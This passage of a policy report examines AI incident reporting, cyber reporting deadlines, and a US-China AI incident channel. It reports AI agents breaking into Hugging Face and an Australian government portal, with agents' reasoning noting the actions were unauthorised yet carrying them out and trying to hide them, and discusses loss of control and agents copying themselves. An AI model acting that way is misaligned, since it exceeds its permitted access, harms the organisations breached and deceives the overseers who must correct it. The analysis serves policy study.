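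The requirements differ in what counts as an incident, what a report must contain and when the reporting period begins. A bank must tell its federal regulator within 36 hours of determining that a serious incident has occurred. If its shares trade publicly, it must also inform investors within four business days of deciding that the incident is material, which is a different test. Electricity companies may have only one hour to report, while a hospital may have 60 days to report a large leak of health records. The study recommended a model definition, deadline and form for agencies to adopt where they could. It did not estimate the total cost of the duplication.

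CIRCIA was supposed to bring some order to this, but it is not yet in effect. CISA, the US cyber-security agency, proposed a rule in April 2024 under which critical infrastructure companies would report a substantial incident within 72 hours of reasonably believing it had occurred, and a ransom payment within 24 hours. CISA estimated that about 316,000 organisations would have to comply, according to Mondaq's *CIRCIA Rule Advances, Bringing New Cyber Reporting Requirements Closer* (2026). The law called for a final rule by autumn 2025, as the law firm Wiley notes in *CISA Reopens Comment Opportunity on Cyber Incident Reporting Requirements* (2026). CISA missed that deadline and a later target of September 2026. It sent the final rule to the White House on 1 October, where officials were still reviewing it on 11 November, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Updates Cyber Incident Reporting Form*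 (2026).

National Law Review's *CIRCIA Final Rule Nears Completion* (2026) forecasts that the rule will take effect in early 2027, almost five years after Congress passed the law. Federal News Network's *White House cyber leader says CIRCIA will harmonize incident reporting* (2026) quotes Sean Cairncross, the US national cyber director, as saying that officials have given "a lot of attention" to fitting it to existing requirements. Much will depend on an exception that lets a company skip reporting to CISA if it has already reported to another federal agency that has an information-sharing agreement with CISA. One report could satisfy several agencies if enough of them sign these agreements, but otherwise CIRCIA will add another rule to the existing 45.

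Harmonisation has also been slow in the EU. Member states had until October 2024 to write NIS2 into national law, and the European Commission opened proceedings against 23 of the 27 for failing to do so fully in time.

China's deadlines are much shorter. Its measures on reporting cybersecurity incidents, in force since November 2025, sort incidents into four severity levels and set these deadlines for all but the lowest.

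| Rule | Who reports | First report | Later reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, NIS2 | Organisations in important sectors | 24 hours after becoming aware of a significant incident | Fuller notification within 72 hours of becoming aware, final report a month after that |
| US, CIRCIA (proposed, not in effect) | Critical infrastructure companies | 72 hours after reasonably believing that a substantial incident has occurred | Supplements when there is new information |
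| China | Operators of critical infrastructure | 1 hour | Final report within 30 days of the end of the response |
| China | Central government bodies | 2 hours | Same |
| China | Other network operators | 4 hours | Same |

In the most serious cases, the Chinese authority that oversees a critical infrastructure operator must pass the operator's report to the national authorities within another half hour. An operator that can't yet explain the cause may report in stages. The authorities may be more lenient with an operator that took reasonable precautions and reported properly.

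A company that works in China, the EU and the US can meet all three reporting deadlines by sending its first few facts within the shortest one. Different deadlines are therefore less of an obstacle than different definitions or forms, because meeting the strictest rule may not satisfy the others. The Chinese measures require information to reach the national authorities within about 90 minutes but, like the AI reporting laws, set no deadline for telling another country.

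### Where trust broke

FIRST is a non-profit incorporated in the United States, so it has to obey American law. In 2019 the US government restricted business with the Chinese telecommunications company Huawei, and that September FIRST suspended Huawei's membership. FIRST said it had to do so to comply with changing US export rules, according to TechNode (2019). Fierce Network reported that Huawei lost access to the groups where members discuss threats and to an automated platform for sharing information about malicious software. Huawei's customers lost some protection as well.

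In March 2022, a month after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, FIRST suspended its members from Russia and Belarus, including a team at Kaspersky, a Russian security company. Kaspersky ICS CERT's *Kaspersky’s statement on the FIRST membership suspension* (2022) argues that the decision called into question the principle of trust between experts. Kaspersky had an obvious interest in staying, and other members had reasons to worry about showing their defences to companies that the Russian state could pressure. Still, a network without Russian teams would get some information about attacks later, if at all. Russia was among the countries that WannaCry hit hardest, and Kaspersky published one of the earliest counts, of 45,000 attacks in 74 countries on the first day.

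FIRST has grown by more than two thirds since it suspended Huawei in 2019, when it had 492 teams. Its newer members include the Cyber Incident Response Center of Ukraine's Ministry of Defence, according to the ministry's announcement. But the network works best among states on reasonable terms, and a warning between rivals may need another route.

The UN directory, a shared list of contacts, could stay available to states under sanctions, because sanctions don't remove a state from the UN. Russia has supported the directory since before it opened. Irina Tyazhlova, a Russian delegate, urged states not to let it remain "on paper" (*Statement by Representative of the Russian Federation Ms.Irina Tyazhlova*). In July 2026 Russia called for improvements to the directory and for cyber exercises under UN auspices, according to NAIIS's *Substantive work of the UN Global Mechanism has commenced* (2026).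 Russia also wants binding treaties on information security, which many Western governments oppose, so its support may be partly tactical. Even so, the directory remains useful to both sides, as do hotlines between leaders.

China's rules on software flaws strain trust in a different way. Since September 2021, companies have had to report flaws in their own products to the industry ministry within 48 hours of learning of them, often before a repair can be ready. Researchers may not share an unpublished flaw with any organisation or person abroad except the product's maker. In November 2021 an engineer at Alibaba Cloud found a severe flaw in Log4j, a free program used in a huge number of other products, and told the American foundation that maintains it, as researchers everywhere would have expected. The ministry then suspended Alibaba Cloud from an information-sharing partnership for six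 months for not promptly telling the ministry too.

Foreign companies fear that Chinese intelligence services will see the reports and use the flaws before anyone can repair them. Microsoft suggested in 2022 that the rule might explain why Chinese state hackers were using more previously unknown flaws. The timing fits, but it doesn't prove that the hackers learned of the flaws from the reports. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act also requires manufacturers to report flaws to government teams within 24 hours, but only if attackers are already exploiting them. And a government can keep a dangerous flaw to itself without any reporting law, as the NSA did with the flaw behind WannaCry.

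AI warnings will raise the same suspicion. If a report explains exactly how a model got past its controls, a rival's intelligence service could use it to cause the same failure. The draft minimum report reduces this risk because it leaves out why the safeguards failed. Governments could also promise to use reports only for defence, but nobody could easily check whether they kept that promise.

### When the AI system is the source

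Response teams have mostly dealt with people who attack computers. Like the financial authorities' lexicon, STIX defines threat actors as people or groups with malicious intent. CISA's new reporting form, released on 9 November 2026, has questions about malware, hacking, social engineering and insider threats, according to MeriTalk. These categories could record how an AI agent broke into a server, but a reader might look for the person behind it. CISA could prevent this by adding the draft minimum report's question about whether an AI system acted without instructions.

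In *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) describe scenarios in which AI agents themselves act against the systems they run on. They asked more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and research which work on AI security mattered most. Trusted systems for sharing information about threats and incidents ranked second, and coordinated response plans ranked third for cost-effectiveness. The paper discloses that several contributors work for companies that sell AI security services and could profit from some of its recommendations. Their support for shared reporting is easier to accept because the incidents of 2026 also suggest it is needed.

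A victim's logs show most of what happened in an ordinary break-in. If an AI agent broke in, the logs show its actions, but only the developer or operator may have its instructions and the record of its reasoning. A national team would therefore need a contact at each major AI developer as well as at its own hospitals and power companies. Lists of suspicious addresses and files would also be less useful, because an agent can choose a different route each time. A description of the agent's behaviour, with the name of the model and the account it used, might help another country more.

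The recipient also needs to know what to do. WannaCry's victims could install a patch that already existed, but if an agent breaks into other organisations' systems because of something it learned in training, there may be no line of code to correct. The developer can restrict the agent's tools, filter its output or retrain it, though retraining can take weeks and may not work. Customers usually can't do any of this.

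An AI incident may be easier to stop than WannaCry was, because a developer that runs a model on its own servers can cut off every user at once. Nobody could switch off WannaCry everywhere until Hutchins happened upon the domain. A developer can't do this for a model that people have downloaded, or for an agent that has copied itself elsewhere. Switching off a widely used model could also do harm if hospitals in a dozen countries rely on it. The instruction in a warning about AI will often be to disconnect the system rather than update it, and a hospital can do so safely only if its staff have practised working without the system.

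## Can rival states warn each other?

Response teams and bank supervisors mostly warn people they have reason to trust. The United States and China compete to lead in AI and accuse each other of hacking, but an AI agent from either country could damage the other's hospitals or power grid. In September 2026, the two governments agreed to set up a communication channel for AI incidents. Two months later, neither appeared to have said publicly who would run it, which incidents would trigger a warning or what a warning would contain.

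### From Geneva to Shenzhen

In November 2023, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Woodside, California, where their governments held their first high-level talks on the dangers of AI. Xi seemed serious about wanting an emergency channel, according to the Los Angeles Times, and officials met in Geneva the following May to start work. The Chinese delegation dismissed American concerns about runaway AI as academic and soon turned the conversation to US controls on exporting advanced chips to China. The newspaper names only American participants in the Geneva meeting, so Chinese officials might describe it differently.

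Biden and Xi did reach one agreement on AI that November, in Peru. They affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. This is narrower than keeping AI out of nuclear command and control, as news reports often describe it, because either country can still use AI to analyse radar data and advise the person who decides. The agreement gave neither side a way to warn the other. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, says he urged the incoming Trump team to continue the talks, but it did not seem particularly interested.

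That changed in spring 2026, after Anthropic announced its Mythos model. Before Trump's visit to Beijing in May, US officials told the Los Angeles Times that the two governments were discussing an emergency channel, though a senior official said its form was "yet to be determined". On 19 May, China's foreign ministry announced that the leaders had agreed to hold a dialogue on AI, according to *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) from the state news agency Xinhua. The United States had made no similar announcement when CSIS, a Washington think tank, reviewed the visit in *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition*.

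On 20 September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed an AI incident alert system to Chinese officials in Manhattan. Stanciuc's *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (2026) reported that the talks left out export controls, which was sensible because they had dominated the Geneva meeting. Bessent and China's vice premier, He Lifeng, agreed to lead a dialogue on AI within their existing trade consultations and held a first session that week, according to Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*. Both governments announced the dialogue and the incident channel when Xi's state visit to Washington ended on 25 September.

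### "Super intelligence" or "AI"

Each government published its own text. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both.

| | White House | Chinese State Council |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the dialogue | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Status | The two countries "established" it | The two sides agreed on its "establishment" |
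| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |

The White House said the leaders had agreed to say "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term. China's foreign ministry said only that it "respects the US side's wording", according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*, and kept using "AI". The two governments' sentences are otherwise so similar that officials probably drafted them together.

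The difference between "super intelligence" and "AI" is mostly political, because US federal agencies now use "super intelligence" for AI in general. But researchers usually use it for a system far more capable than any human, which no one claims to have built. An American official could therefore avoid reporting an embarrassing failure by arguing that an ordinary coding agent is not "super intelligence". A Chinese official could read "AI incident" broadly enough to include a wave of deepfakes, which China's minister of state security ranks among the worst dangers. One sentence saying that both terms refer to the same systems would solve the first problem. Solving the second would require a definition of "incident", which neither text contains.

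### Did the November exchange take place?

Bessent said in a speech on 10 November that the dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". The two sides would set up a direct channel to alert each other to serious incidents, and he expected them to compare ways of testing models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A week later, neither side had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

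Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), has one general sentence on AI, in which Xi calls for more communication to guard against safety risks and keep AI under human control. The account does not mention the incident channel.

American officials described a more productive meeting. Bessent said the next day that the leaders had agreed that no major military operation should begin without a human involved. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how this would work or be monitored. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports that Trump, also on 20 November, announced that he and Xi would create "joint guardrails" for AI, again without details. Xinhua's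 account mentions neither agreement, so for now both are best treated as American descriptions of a conversation.

The two governments had set the next round of the dialogue, which was separate from the leaders' meeting, for 27 November, according to *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a report in the Taiwanese newspaper UDN. *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), a Caixin commentary by Gilad Abiri published three days before that date, still describes the round as due in November. There is no confirmation that it took place.

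Placing the dialogue within the trade talks helps because Bessent and He already meet often and have authority from their leaders. But they are not the people who would read an agent's logs during an overnight emergency. If the trade talks collapsed, the AI dialogue could collapse with them, perhaps when tension made a warning most useful. The talks have survived some friction so far. On 16 November, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese companies rent in foreign data centres, but the leaders still met in Shenzhen three days later.

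### Why a government might stay silent

An agent run by an American company could break into a Chinese power company's network, as OpenAI's agent broke into Australia's Medicare portal. If the US government found out before China did, it would have at least four reasons not to send a warning.

- A warning could reveal a capability. If the agent belongs to an unreleased model, China would learn what the model can do.
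- It could reveal a weakness that Chinese intelligence could exploit in other American agents.
- It would invite blame. Australia is an ally, and its prime minister still publicly criticised OpenAI's response. Chinese officials might demand compensation or use the report as propaganda.
- China might not believe it. American intelligence agencies do break into Chinese networks, so an "accident" in a power company would sound like a convenient excuse. After the May summit, Trump told reporters that Xi had raised American attacks on China, according to CSIS.

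Staying silent is also risky, because Chinese engineers may find the intrusion themselves, trace it to American computers and conclude that the US is preparing to cut off their electricity. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, the researcher Christopher LaRoche warns that it is unclear how either government could assure the other that such an intrusion was not a deliberate attack.

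A simple inequality shows how these considerations fit together. Let *c* be the cost to the US of sending the warning, *p* the chance that China would otherwise notice the intrusion and take it for an attack, and *L* the loss to the US if that happened. Let *q* be the share of this danger that a warning would remove. A government that cares only about its own immediate interests will send the warning if

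*c* < *p* × *q* × *L*

Nobody can measure these quantities well. But if the incident stays inside a laboratory, *p* is close to zero and the government stays silent, however much the other side could learn from it. A channel between rivals will probably carry few warnings about near misses. It is better suited to incidents that have already reached the other country's systems.

If China would dismiss any warning as a lie, *q* is also close to zero. The US could make its warning more believable by naming the accounts and internet addresses the agent used, so Chinese engineers could check the warning and block the agent. A spy would rarely give away working access to a power company, so these details would be stronger evidence than a diplomat's assurance. They would not be proof, because a clever spy might give up one way in to protect another.

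An agreement can also reduce *c*. The draft minimum report already leaves out why the safeguards failed, and the governments could promise not to treat a warning as an admission of legal responsibility. Paul Triolo, a specialist on Chinese technology policy, told the US government broadcaster VOA that how long the channel lasts will depend on how the two sides protect sensitive information.

The inequality doesn't account for future incidents. A government that wants the other side to warn it next time has a reason to accept *c* now, even if this warning does it little good. This reason is strongest when the two sides expect similar numbers of incidents. At present, US companies develop more frontier models than Chinese companies, so most early warnings would probably go from Washington to Beijing, and some American officials would see that as a bad deal for the US.

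### Traps and head starts

Sullivan told the Los Angeles Times that Chinese officials naturally see any American proposal to limit a capability "as being a trap". The suspicion is reasonable from Beijing's perspective, because the US already restricts the chips that Chinese companies can buy, and a country that is behind has the most to lose from an agreement to slow down.

The US worries that talks will help a competitor. According to the Los Angeles Times, China has often won concessions in negotiations by claiming to be behind the US. Washington believes in hindsight that China did this when it joined the World Trade Organization and in the cyber talks under President Barack Obama. Daniel Remler, who took part in the Geneva talks for the State Department, doubts that China is as uninterested in highly general AI as it says. He thinks it is behind because it lacks computing power, not because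 it chose a different goal.

Within a few weeks in September 2026, Trump called warnings about AI's existential dangers a "sick conspiracy" to help China win, and Chinese state-backed media called similar warnings fearmongering meant to help the US, according to ChinaTechNews.

These objections are much stronger against limits on development than against warnings. Agreeing to stop training large models means giving up something valuable, whereas a country can report a break-in an hour after discovering it and still build whatever it likes. Exchanging test methods is a harder case, because a good test can also help a developer improve its model. A first agreement could therefore cover only incidents and leave testing for later. Abiri's commentary proposes a more ambitious next topic, what developers must do before they release a system, but this would raise the argument about traps again.

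### Hotlines that nobody answered

The best-known crisis channel, the hotline between Washington and Moscow, began in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis. Officials chose teleprinters over telephones so that each side could read, translate and think about a message before answering. In June 1967, during the Six-Day War, Israeli forces attacked an American ship, the USS *Liberty*. The US sent carrier aircraft towards the ship and used the hotline to tell Moscow that they were only going to investigate. Without this message, Soviet officers might have thought that the US was joining the war. A channel for AI crises would likewise have to carry quick explanations of activity that looks hostile.

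US-China military channels have a worse record. In 2021 Kurt Campbell, then the White House coordinator for the Indo-Pacific, said that when the US had used its hotlines to China, they had rung for hours in an empty room. In August 2022 China suspended several military contacts after the speaker of the US House of Representatives visited Taiwan. In February 2023, after the US shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the country, the US defence secretary asked for a secure call with his Chinese counterpart. China declined, and its defence ministry later said the US had not created the right atmosphere for a conversation. At Woodside, the US and Chinese leaders agreed to restore the suspended contacts and also discussed AI.

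These cases suggest that China's leaders see military contact as something they can withdraw to show displeasure. They may also worry that a reliable hotline makes it safer for the US to send ships and aircraft close to China. A Chinese officer may not be allowed to say anything until the leadership has decided on its position, which can take many hours. An AI channel run by defence ministers would probably have all these problems.

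Written warnings between technical offices could work even when a government refuses to take calls, because a duty officer can receive a message and block an internet address without agreeing to a conversation. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) calls for Washington and Beijing to get into the habit of talking before a crisis. Routine contact would also show each side which messages the other normally answers, so it could recognize an unusual silence.

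A warning can also fail after it arrives, if the government that receives it does not get it to the people who need it. In January 1995 scientists in Norway launched a rocket to study the northern lights. Norway had told Russia in advance through the right channel, but Russia did not pass the message on to its radar crews, who thought the rocket might be an American missile. Before the rocket fell into the sea, President Boris Yeltsin's aides had activated the case from which he could authorise a nuclear strike.

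### The 2015 cyber agreement

In September 2015 Obama and Xi agreed that neither government would steal companies' secrets through hacking, or knowingly support such theft, to give its own firms an advantage. They also promised to answer each other's requests for help with malicious cyber activity, and planned regular ministerial meetings and a hotline for problems in handling those requests.

By mid-2016, the security company FireEye was seeing far fewer break-ins by China-based groups. But the decline had begun about a year before the agreement, and a reorganisation of the Chinese military may explain part of it. Some groups may also have become better at hiding. By late 2018, US officials were accusing China of breaking its promise, and prosecutors had charged two Chinese citizens over a long hacking campaign.

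The agreement is therefore weak evidence both for and against a warning channel between rivals. It may have reduced theft for a while, but it did not last once relations worsened. China had to give up something profitable, whereas a government using an incident channel only has to admit an accident. But silence may be harder to detect than theft, because a stolen design sometimes turns up in a competitor's product, while a government that keeps quiet about an escaped agent may leave no trace of having known. Neither side should assume that a lack of warnings shows that the channel is working.

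### The convention after Chernobyl

The reactor at Chernobyl exploded early on 26 April 1986. On the morning of 28 April, workers at a Swedish nuclear plant more than 1,000 kilometres away set off radiation alarms, and Swedish officials began asking Moscow questions. The Soviet Union announced the accident that evening.

Government experts drafted the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident in the summer of 1986, and states adopted it on 26 September, during the Cold War. The US, the Soviet Union and China all signed it that day. A state must "forthwith" notify other states that an accident could affect, either directly or through the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), and say what happened, when and exactly where. It must also send further details, such as weather conditions and measurements of the release, as they become available. Each state names a contact point,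 and the IAEA's is available at all hours. States kept their own nuclear laws, regulators and reactor designs.

The convention shows that rivals can agree quickly on a narrow duty to warn, but they had just experienced a disaster, and nothing on that scale has happened with AI. The convention also does not require states to report accidents with nuclear weapons, the most sensitive cases, although the nuclear powers said they would do so voluntarily. An AI agreement will probably need a similar exception for military systems, even though military accidents might be the most dangerous to misread.

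A release of radiation is also hard to hide because neighbouring countries can measure it, but governments do not always report one. In autumn 2017, monitoring stations across Europe detected a cloud of radioactive ruthenium. Later studies traced it to the southern Urals in Russia, where there is a large nuclear fuel reprocessing plant. Russia denied that the plant had had an accident and sent no notification. The amounts that reached Europe were too small to endanger health, so Russia could argue that the convention did not apply. A government could stay silent more easily about an AI agent that other countries have not detected.

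### Eighteen days without two models

Distrust of foreigners can affect friendly countries as much as rivals. In June 2026 a US government directive told Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, after concern about a reported way around their safeguards. Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?* reports that Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone for 18 days. The article says the episode raised questions about the evidence for the restriction and how anyone could have it reviewed.

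The directive applied to foreign nationals in general, so it covered Canadian and Japanese users as well as Chinese ones. Americans lost access too. If a foreign hospital had built one of these models into its work, the measure meant to contain the danger would have caused an outage there. A government that orders a company to cut off foreign users should therefore warn other governments, preferably beforehand. Most fields of the draft minimum report would suit such a warning. The government may have to keep its reason secret, but it can still say when access will end and when it expects to review the decision.

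A better way to check identity would have made the shutdown narrower, but the allies would still have lost access under the directive. They need an arrangement with the US government about which users, such as hospitals and the teams that defend power grids, can keep using a restricted model.

The US-China channel connects only two governments, so it does not solve this problem. On 21 September, 22 leaders, including those of Australia, Canada, Germany and Singapore, called on governments to share reports of serious AI incidents. Neither the US nor China signed the call, although they announced their own channel four days later. If an American AI agent broke into another Australian portal, the new channel would help Australia only if the US or China chose to pass the warning on.

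### Which incidents a first agreement could cover

Bessent has said that each side should be able to promptly warn the other about serious incidents involving its own models, but "serious" doesn't specify what should trigger a warning. Analysts who spoke to VOA suggested more specific triggers. Bessent has also named two threats that the dialogue could cover, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. A useful way to test these ideas is to imagine that the Medicare breach had involved a Chinese government portal instead of the Australian one.

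| Possible trigger | Raised by | Would it cover the breach? | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| An autonomous agent gains unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in the other country | Paul Triolo, DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group | Yes | May include many minor cases |
| An incident causes serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental AI-driven attack that shuts a hospital | Kyle Chan, Brookings Institution | No | The warning comes after the harm |
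| An accident or unexpected behaviour happens during AI research | Melanie Sisson, Brookings Institution | Yes | Exposes work inside laboratories |
| Someone deliberately uses AI to attack | Melanie Sisson | No | No state will report its own attacks |
| Nobody can control an autonomous agent | Scott Bessent | Unclear | "Control" needs a definition |
| Non-state groups gain cyber or biological weapons capabilities | Scott Bessent | No | The evidence may come from spies |

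Triolo's trigger is the best place to start because it applies whether or not the incident caused harm. The incident has also already crossed the border, so the government sending the warning has a selfish reason to explain it. The governments could exclude minor cases by starting with incidents at public agencies, hospitals, banks, and power, water and transport systems. An agent that only fills in a public form would not count, because it has not got past any access control.

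The agreement should also include Chan's trigger, since a hospital that has lost its systems needs help however the incident started. Research accidents that stay inside a laboratory should probably be left out for now. Both governments would want to keep them secret, and a duty that both sides expect to break would weaken the agreement's other duties.

The agreement also needs a way for governments to ask each other questions. If Chinese engineers find an unknown agent in a water company's network, their government should be able to send its address and behaviour to Washington and ask whether an American developer recognises it. The US and the Soviet Union made a comparable arrangement in 1971 that covered even events they could not explain. Each promised to notify the other at once of any accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that might involve a nuclear detonation and could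 lead to war, or if its warning systems detected unidentified objects that could create such a risk.

A question also reveals that the sender has found the agent, so a government might prefer to watch in silence. It would be more likely to ask if the other side had promised to reply within a few hours, even if only to say "we don't know yet". The US could give an informative reply only if it could get the facts from its developers, which is why Triolo says both countries first need domestic reporting systems.

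Most messages could go between technical staff, whom Triolo would place in existing AI safety institutions or new regulators. Sisson would quickly warn both leaders if an incident affected nuclear command or similarly critical infrastructure. Leaders should rarely be contacted this way, because a leader who hears about every compromised website will soon delegate the job.

Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks September's results may be close to the most the relationship allows. If he is right, the governments could still do useful work on the channel they have announced, for example by each writing down what they would have sent, and what they would have wanted to receive, if OpenAI's agents had broken into a Chinese company in July.

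## How can governments act together when they disagree about the risk?

Governments can share a report form and telephone number and still disagree about how dangerous AI is. President Trump dismissed warnings about AI's existential dangers the same month his government agreed to an incident channel with China. These positions are compatible, because an official who thinks a catastrophe is very unlikely can still want to hear about a stray AI agent in the national power grid.

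### Four kinds of uncertainty

Officials who call a risk "uncertain" may be unsure how likely severe harm is, whether AI caused a particular event, how far the event has spread, or whether it was an accident, misuse or an attack. Investigators can often answer the questions about a particular event within days or months. The likelihood of severe harm is harder to determine because it depends partly on AI systems that nobody has built yet.

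*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) drew on more than 100 experts and found them divided over how likely humans are to lose control of AI. Some consider it implausible because they expect that AI systems will never become capable enough or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. Others think that even human extinction is plausible. The two groups have different expectations about what future systems will be able to do, how they will behave and where people will deploy them.

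Governments may disagree partly because they use "loss of control" to mean different things. Bengio and colleagues use it for cases in which regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a group of 40 experts, uses it more broadly in *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), for cases in which humans cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, people eventually stopped them. The breach arguably fits the panel's definition, but it does not fit the narrower one. If one government puts the risk of losing control at 1 per cent and another at 10 per cent, they may be estimating different things.

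The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor have argued that estimates of the probability of extinction from AI are too unreliable to guide policy, because there are no comparable past events to count and no tested theory to calculate from. Both contributed to the 2026 report, so even experts working on the same project disagree about this. The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI gave no probability or date for a severe loss of control in its September brief on the Hugging Face breach, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*.

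Assessments also go out of date quickly. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues wrote that there were no reports of general-purpose AI systems carrying out a real cyberattack from start to finish. Five months later, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face with no human directing the individual steps.

It can also be hard to tell whether AI caused an event. When reported cyberattacks increase, attackers may be using AI, or defenders may be detecting more attacks. Bengio and colleagues therefore judge AI's contribution separately for each type of attack. They think AI very likely contributed to the rise in phishing and deepfakes, but that its role in data and password theft was limited and probably secondary to other causes.

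Investigators of the Hugging Face breach knew that AI agents were responsible but still had to find out how far the activity had spread. About 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and the activity extended to an OpenAI research cluster, according to dpa-AFX's *UN Panel Calls For Stronger Safeguards As AI Agents Advance*. An incident's spread is harder to trace when thousands of businesses build on the same model, because a fault in the model can affect all of them. Even a complete list of a developer's customers may not include everyone affected, since separately developed models can share weaknesses.

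The breach was also hard to classify as an accident, misuse or an attack. Cooperativa's *ONU alerta* (2026) reports that the UN panel called the agents' conduct malicious because their written reasoning identified the actions as unauthorised, but they still carried them out and tried to hide them. Hindustan Times' *UN panel raises questions about the way AI models are currently trained* says the models were probably not acting out of spontaneous malice, since they were taking part in an internal test of hacking skills. The panel's default explanation is that OpenAI neglected basic cybersecurity, but it is more worried that training can lead agents to adopt their own goals.

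These readings can all be partly right. The breach was an accident for OpenAI, which had not ordered it, and an attack for Hugging Face. But if a warning uses the word "malicious", a foreign ministry may assume that a person or a state was behind the breach. The draft minimum report already covers whether the AI system acted without instructions, and a sender could add whether the system concealed what it did.

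### When is it worth acting?

Governments do not have to settle all this before they act. A simple rule, more general than the one for warnings between rivals, is to act when

*p* × *L* > *C*

where *p* is the chance of serious harm, *L* is the loss that acting would avert, and *C* is the cost of acting. Dividing both sides by *L* gives the lowest risk at which acting is worthwhile, *C*/*L*.

Suppose an AI agent is malfunctioning in several countries and could cause a loss of $1 billion. Government A puts the chance of that loss at 1 per cent, and government B puts it at 10 per cent. The expected benefit of preventing the loss is therefore $10 million by A's estimate and $100 million by B's.

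| Action | Cost | Lowest risk that justifies it | Government A (1%) | Government B (10%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warn other governments | $5 million | 0.5% | Acts | Acts |
| Shut the agent down | $50 million | 5% | Does not act | Acts |
| Suspend all similar agents | $200 million | 20% | Does not act | Does not act |

Governments A and B have risk estimates that differ by a factor of ten, but they disagree about whether to act only when the action costs between $10 million and $100 million. Both would send the warning, which costs less than that, and neither would suspend all similar agents, which costs more.

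Governments that disagree about the risk often disagree about regulation too, because it puts costs on many companies for years. A government can therefore reject a licensing law as too expensive and still agree to exchange warnings.

The example overstates the value of warnings by assuming that a warning averts as much loss as a shutdown. A warning averts loss only if somebody acts on it. If it averted only a tenth of the loss, *L* would be $100 million and the lowest risk that justifies a warning would rise to 5 per cent, so A would not issue one. Agreement on warnings depends on keeping them cheap and useful, which favours short reports that list what the recipient should do.

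### Who counts what as a loss?

The size of *L* is in dispute. If a government believes an incident could lead to human extinction, it may treat *L* as almost unlimited. Even a tiny *p* would then justify any expense, and the rule would no longer help the government choose between actions.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) offers a way to examine claims about existential risk by breaking the path to catastrophe into steps. The path runs from a dangerous AI-related process to real effects, wide spread, failed intervention, civilisation-scale catastrophe, failed recovery and finally a permanent outcome such as extinction. Evidence for one step does not necessarily support the others. The paper declines to estimate a probability, but a calculation shows how moderate disagreement about each step can lead to very different estimates of the outcome. If each of the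 six transitions has a 50 per cent chance once the previous one has happened, the whole sequence has a chance of about 1.6 per cent. At 80 per cent each, the chance is about 26 per cent.

Duty officers should therefore count only the loss that this incident could cause in the coming days or weeks. Their governments can argue about what it might lead to after that when they debate regulation.

A state may also ignore losses that fall on others. Suppose $950 million of the $1 billion loss would fall abroad and the government counts only the $50 million at home. Even at B's estimate of 10 per cent, the expected loss would then be $5 million, no more than the warning would cost. If B counted foreign losses at a tenth of their value, it would send the warning, but A would not. Rivals also have strategic reasons to stay silent. A duty to warn, like the one in the nuclear convention, is meant to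 make governments send warnings that their own calculations would not justify, and it is most useful when the danger is mainly to other countries.

### False alarms

At a risk of 1 per cent, about 99 out of 100 warnings would be false alarms. The simple rule treats each warning separately, so it leaves out how those false alarms affect people's response to the next warning.

Tornado warnings provide some evidence. The economists Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter reported in 2009 that US tornadoes killed and injured more people in areas where a higher share of recent warnings had been false alarms. An increase of one standard deviation in that share raised expected deaths by 12 to 29 per cent. People probably became slower to take shelter, although the study measured casualties, not behaviour. About three-quarters of tornado warnings were false alarms, a much lower rate than 99 in 100.

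Professionals ignore warnings too. A 2006 review of computer systems that warn doctors about unsafe prescriptions found that doctors overrode between 49 and 96 per cent of the alerts. Many overrides were probably correct, because the alerts were often irrelevant to the patient. But a doctor or duty officer who overrides alerts all day can easily miss an important one.

The rule can include this cost. If *T* is the future loss that one false alarm causes by weakening trust, a government should send a warning when

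*p* × *L* > *C* + (1 − *p*) × *T*

In the illustration, A stops sending warnings once *T* exceeds about $5 million, while B continues until *T* reaches about $106 million. Loss of trust can therefore break the agreement on warnings, with the more sceptical government the first to stop sending them.

Public alarm adds to the costs. In May 2011, during an *E. coli* outbreak in Germany that killed about 50 people, officials in Hamburg named Spanish cucumbers as a source. Within days, tests showed that the bacteria on the cucumbers were a different strain. By then sales had collapsed, and Spanish growers put their losses at about €200 million a week. European investigators later traced the outbreak to sprouted fenugreek seeds from Egypt.

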